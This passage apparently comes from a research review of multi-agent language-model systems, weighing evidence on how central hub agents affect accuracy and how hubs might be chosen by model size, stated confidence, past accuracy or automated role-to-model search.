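Correct answers became more common and hallucinations rarer in networks whose central agents were the reliable ones, and the reverse happened in networks whose central agents were less reliable. Zhang and Krishnamurthy also report that false claims spread faster and further from central agents, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained, and that true claims also spread better from the centre. This agrees with Regan and colleagues' results with planted hubs. But Zhang and Krishnamurthy's text describes their chart as comparing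 central and peripheral sources, while the caption describes it as comparing the two kinds of network, so the separate effect of position is hard to judge.

This test varied how reliable the central agent's content was. Every agent ran on the same model, so the test did not show what happens when a more capable model is at the centre.

### Weakening the pull of prominent agents

In another test, the researchers reduced the advantage of the favoured role. If w is the communication that a receiver grants to a sender, they replaced it with

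max(w − β, 0)

on links from the favoured role to the other one, for example from Explainers to Verifiers. A larger β weakens these links, and β = 0 leaves them unchanged.

A larger β modestly increased the share of correct answers when the favoured agents were less reliable, and gradually reduced it when they were more reliable. Answer quality in debates followed the same pattern, though Gemini-3.1-Pro scored it against reference answers it had written itself. Each setting had 50 tasks, and Gemini-3.5-Flash was again the only model tested.

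Zhang and Krishnamurthy recommend strengthening preferential attachment when it favours capable agents, but β was never negative, so their experiment only weakened links. The decline in accuracy is a reason not to weaken a good hierarchy, but it does not show that strengthening one would help further. Applying the advice also requires solving the original problem of knowing whether the central agents are the reliable ones.

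### How much of the hierarchy the software created

The software limited the agents' choice by deciding which of them could meet, and it favoured the type that already had more communication. With the paper's settings, if half of the agents belong to a type that has 60% of the communication at step 100, the software picks that type 58% of the time. If agents had no preferences and treated every sender the same, about 37% of the lead that a type happened to have at step 10 would, on average, remain at step 100.

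Chance alone would not put the same type ahead in run after run, so the agents' preferences must have mattered, but the software's rule probably enlarged the gaps. Zhang and Krishnamurthy compare their networks with random ones that lack this rule. A comparison in which the software picks both types equally often would show how much the agents contributed.

The rule also applied only to types of agent. Within a type, the software picked agents at random, so a hub was no more likely to receive a proposal than a newcomer of the same type. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent attracts links because it is already a hub.

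The influence measure is another difficulty, because a type of agent can score high by receiving fewer messages. If two types each send half of all communication, but one receives a third and the other two thirds, their influence (share sent divided by share received) is 1.5 and 0.75, even though neither reaches more readers. Verifiers may score low partly because they accept more messages to have something to check.

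In this study, a "stronger" model is a larger or newer one, not one more likely to answer the question correctly. One example asks for the name of a place that a fur trader praised. The answer, Spearhead, appears in only one of the five snippets, so an agent that holds this snippet is the knowledgeable one, even if it runs on the smallest model. According to the paper, the two types had comparable accuracy at the start.

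The instructions told each receiver to judge the sender's reliability by how persuasive, representative and confident its pitch was, but did not ask receivers to check answers. They also revealed the sender's role and model name, so a receiver could have preferred GPT-4.1 for its name, or an Explainer because the title sounds useful. Agents that choose their own hub on such grounds may pick the one that argues best rather than the most accurate one.

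### Choosing by model size or solo accuracy

A developer who chooses the hub by size or solo score, the simplest methods, can pick the wrong model when the hub decides the group's answer. *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement* (2025) compared six models at merging other agents' responses into one answer. Qwen3-32B was 8 points more accurate than Llama-3.3-70B when each answered MMLU-Pro questions alone, but 4 points less accurate when it merged other agents' answers. Solo scores went together with merging skill only on a test of following instructions.

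Training can also improve this skill. In *How to Train a Leader* (2025), Gemma-2-9B scored 73.8% on MMLU when it led a team without leadership training, one point less than it scored alone. After training as a leader, it scored 75.0%. The gains were larger on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (from 75.9% to 81.3%), and on mathematics (from 65.5% to 69.7%). Candidates for a deciding hub should therefore be tested in that role, with reports from the agents they will work with.

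### Choosing by confidence

An agent's confidence can change from one question to the next, unlike its solo score. Confidence already seems to affect how much agents influence each other. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen averaging model to debates and found that the weights changed with the question. An agent's confidence relative to the others was the main predictor of its influence. They calculated confidence from how concentrated an agent's initial beliefs were, and the agents did not state these beliefs to each other. A confident agent may therefore become a kind of hub even in a network where every agent has the same number of links.

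Bause and colleagues also derive when it pays to follow the most confident agent instead of averaging everyone's beliefs. They measure error by the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth. The error of an average equals the mean of the agents' own errors minus D, a measure of how much their beliefs differ. Let G be the amount by which the mean of the agents' errors exceeds the best agent's error on that question, and let R be the extra error from picking the most confident agent when another one is better. Following the most confident agent wins if

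mean(G) > mean(R) + mean(D).

For example, two agents disagree about a true/false claim, one with 90% confidence and the other with 70%. If the more confident agent is right, G is 0.48, R is 0 and D is 0.18, so following it reduces the error by 0.30. If it is wrong, G is 0.72, R is 1.44 and D is again 0.18, so following it adds 0.90. The more confident agent must therefore be right in at least 75% of such disagreements. If both agents were perfectly calibrated and erred independently, it would be right in 79% of them. That leaves little room for overconfidence. (The example concerns the probabilities. With two agents, the average would favour the same answer.)

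A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still not help in choosing a hub. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that is right 65% of the time and always states 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Choosing a hub by confidence requires agents to be more confident when they are right, and different models to use the confidence scale in the same way.

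The evidence on stated confidence is mixed:

- Small models are the worst case. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right.
- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, and two models did better than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline.
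- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra state its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. Its stated chance was higher for a problem it settled than for one it did not in about 71% of such pairs.

The 71% is slightly above the two in three in the opening example, and the model achieved it on problems it had selected as having at least a 50% chance of success. However, the figure measures how well one model ranked different problems. Ranking different models on one problem may be harder, because an overconfident model can report the highest confidence every time. If that model were made the hub, it could outweigh correct reports, as in the toilet-lid example.

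A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but this signal was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal reduced calibration error considerably. The method requires access to this internal activity, which developers usually lack when they use a commercial model through its maker's service.

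Methods that use confidence can also be good at producing agreement but not at finding the truth. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (2025) makes a leader of whichever agent in each camp has the strongest belief, and the other agents then listen only to the leaders. According to its theorem, this makes opinions converge fastest on the leaders' average, so if the leaders are wrong, the group will reach the wrong answer sooner.

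### Choosing by past accuracy on similar questions

A record of graded answers does not depend on what an agent says about itself. In the example with accuracies of 65% and 35%, suppose that the developer can sort questions into kinds, and that within each kind the same candidate is always better. If the developer tested both candidates on ten questions of one kind and chose the one with more right answers, tossing a coin if they tied, the choice would be correct about 91% of the time, far above the two in three that the example requires.

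Small differences take many more graded questions to detect. A developer would need nearly 290 to identify the better of two agents that are right 70% and 65% of the time, again with about 90% reliability. Choosing the worse of these two would do little harm, however.

The harder part is deciding which past questions are similar. Choosing an agent by its record on a whole question set can at best match the best single model, which in Pappu and colleagues' table fell 5 to 19 points short of a perfect selector. Finer categories could recover some of that gap, but each would contain fewer graded questions. A record also doesn't show which agent holds the decisive document, as in the Spearhead question.

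### Optimising which role gets which model

A developer can try different assignments and keep the one that works best for the group, instead of rating agents separately. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*. In their centralised system, three specialists worked in parallel, and a summariser acted as a deciding hub by reading their responses and giving the final answer.

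The search could choose among five models, from Qwen3.5-4B to the much more expensive DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It changed prompts and models together. Another model judged each change by its effect on the agent's own output, on the agents that read that output and on the final answer, and cost counted against the change. The table gives average scores on five sets of tasks covering mathematics, science, tool use, programming and questions that combine several documents. Cost is in millions of tokens, weighted by price.

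| System | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, optimised prompt | 68.25 | 30.7 |
| Group, all DeepSeek-V4-Pro, original prompts | 68.17 | 184.6 |
| Group, all DeepSeek-V4-Pro, optimised prompts | 69.79 | 208.3 |
| Group, prompts optimised first and models afterwards | 66.39 | 64.2 |
| Group, prompts and models optimised together | 70.40 | 30.9 |

The mixed group matched the best all-Pro group at 85% lower cost. It also scored about two points more than a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent that cost the same. Its 0.61-point lead over the all-Pro group is less convincing because it depends on the mathematics problems, where the mixed group scored 82.4% and the all-Pro group 78.1%. On the other four sets combined, the mixed group was 0.3 points behind.

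The search's assignments seem to contradict the proposal to put the largest model at the hub. The search chose the small Qwen3.5-9B most often (43.5%) for roles that summarise or process information in a fixed format, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash most often (45.5%) for roles that reason or verify. DeepSeek-V4-Pro filled at most 8.7% of the first group of roles. Merging three good answers may require less ability than producing them.

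The design also favoured this outcome. Every agent started with Qwen3.5-9B, and the search instructions usually limited moves to one level per round. Reaching DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes three moves, and the search had three rounds. The figures also combine summarising with other routine roles, so they do not show which model the summariser received. A direct test would keep the specialists and prompts fixed and change only the summariser's model.

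An assignment found on one set of problems also worked on a similar set. When Cai and colleagues optimised the group on a different collection of mathematics problems, it scored 81.3% on the original collection, compared with 82.4% when they optimised it on questions from the original collection. This supports using past performance on similar tasks to choose an assignment. The search did not need correct answers.

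However, the assignment stays the same for every question in a set. Cai and colleagues tested a version that comes closer to a separate assignment for each question. In it, a Qwen3.5-9B selector decided which role should work next, based on the question and the responses so far. With the original prompts and the same model in all working roles, groups scored higher in this version than in the centralised one with each of the five models. The gain was 6.7 points with Qwen3.5-4B and 1.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two versions also used different roles, so the selector may not account for the whole gain. It also chose between roles that ran on the same model, which is easier than identifying which of several models has the right answer.
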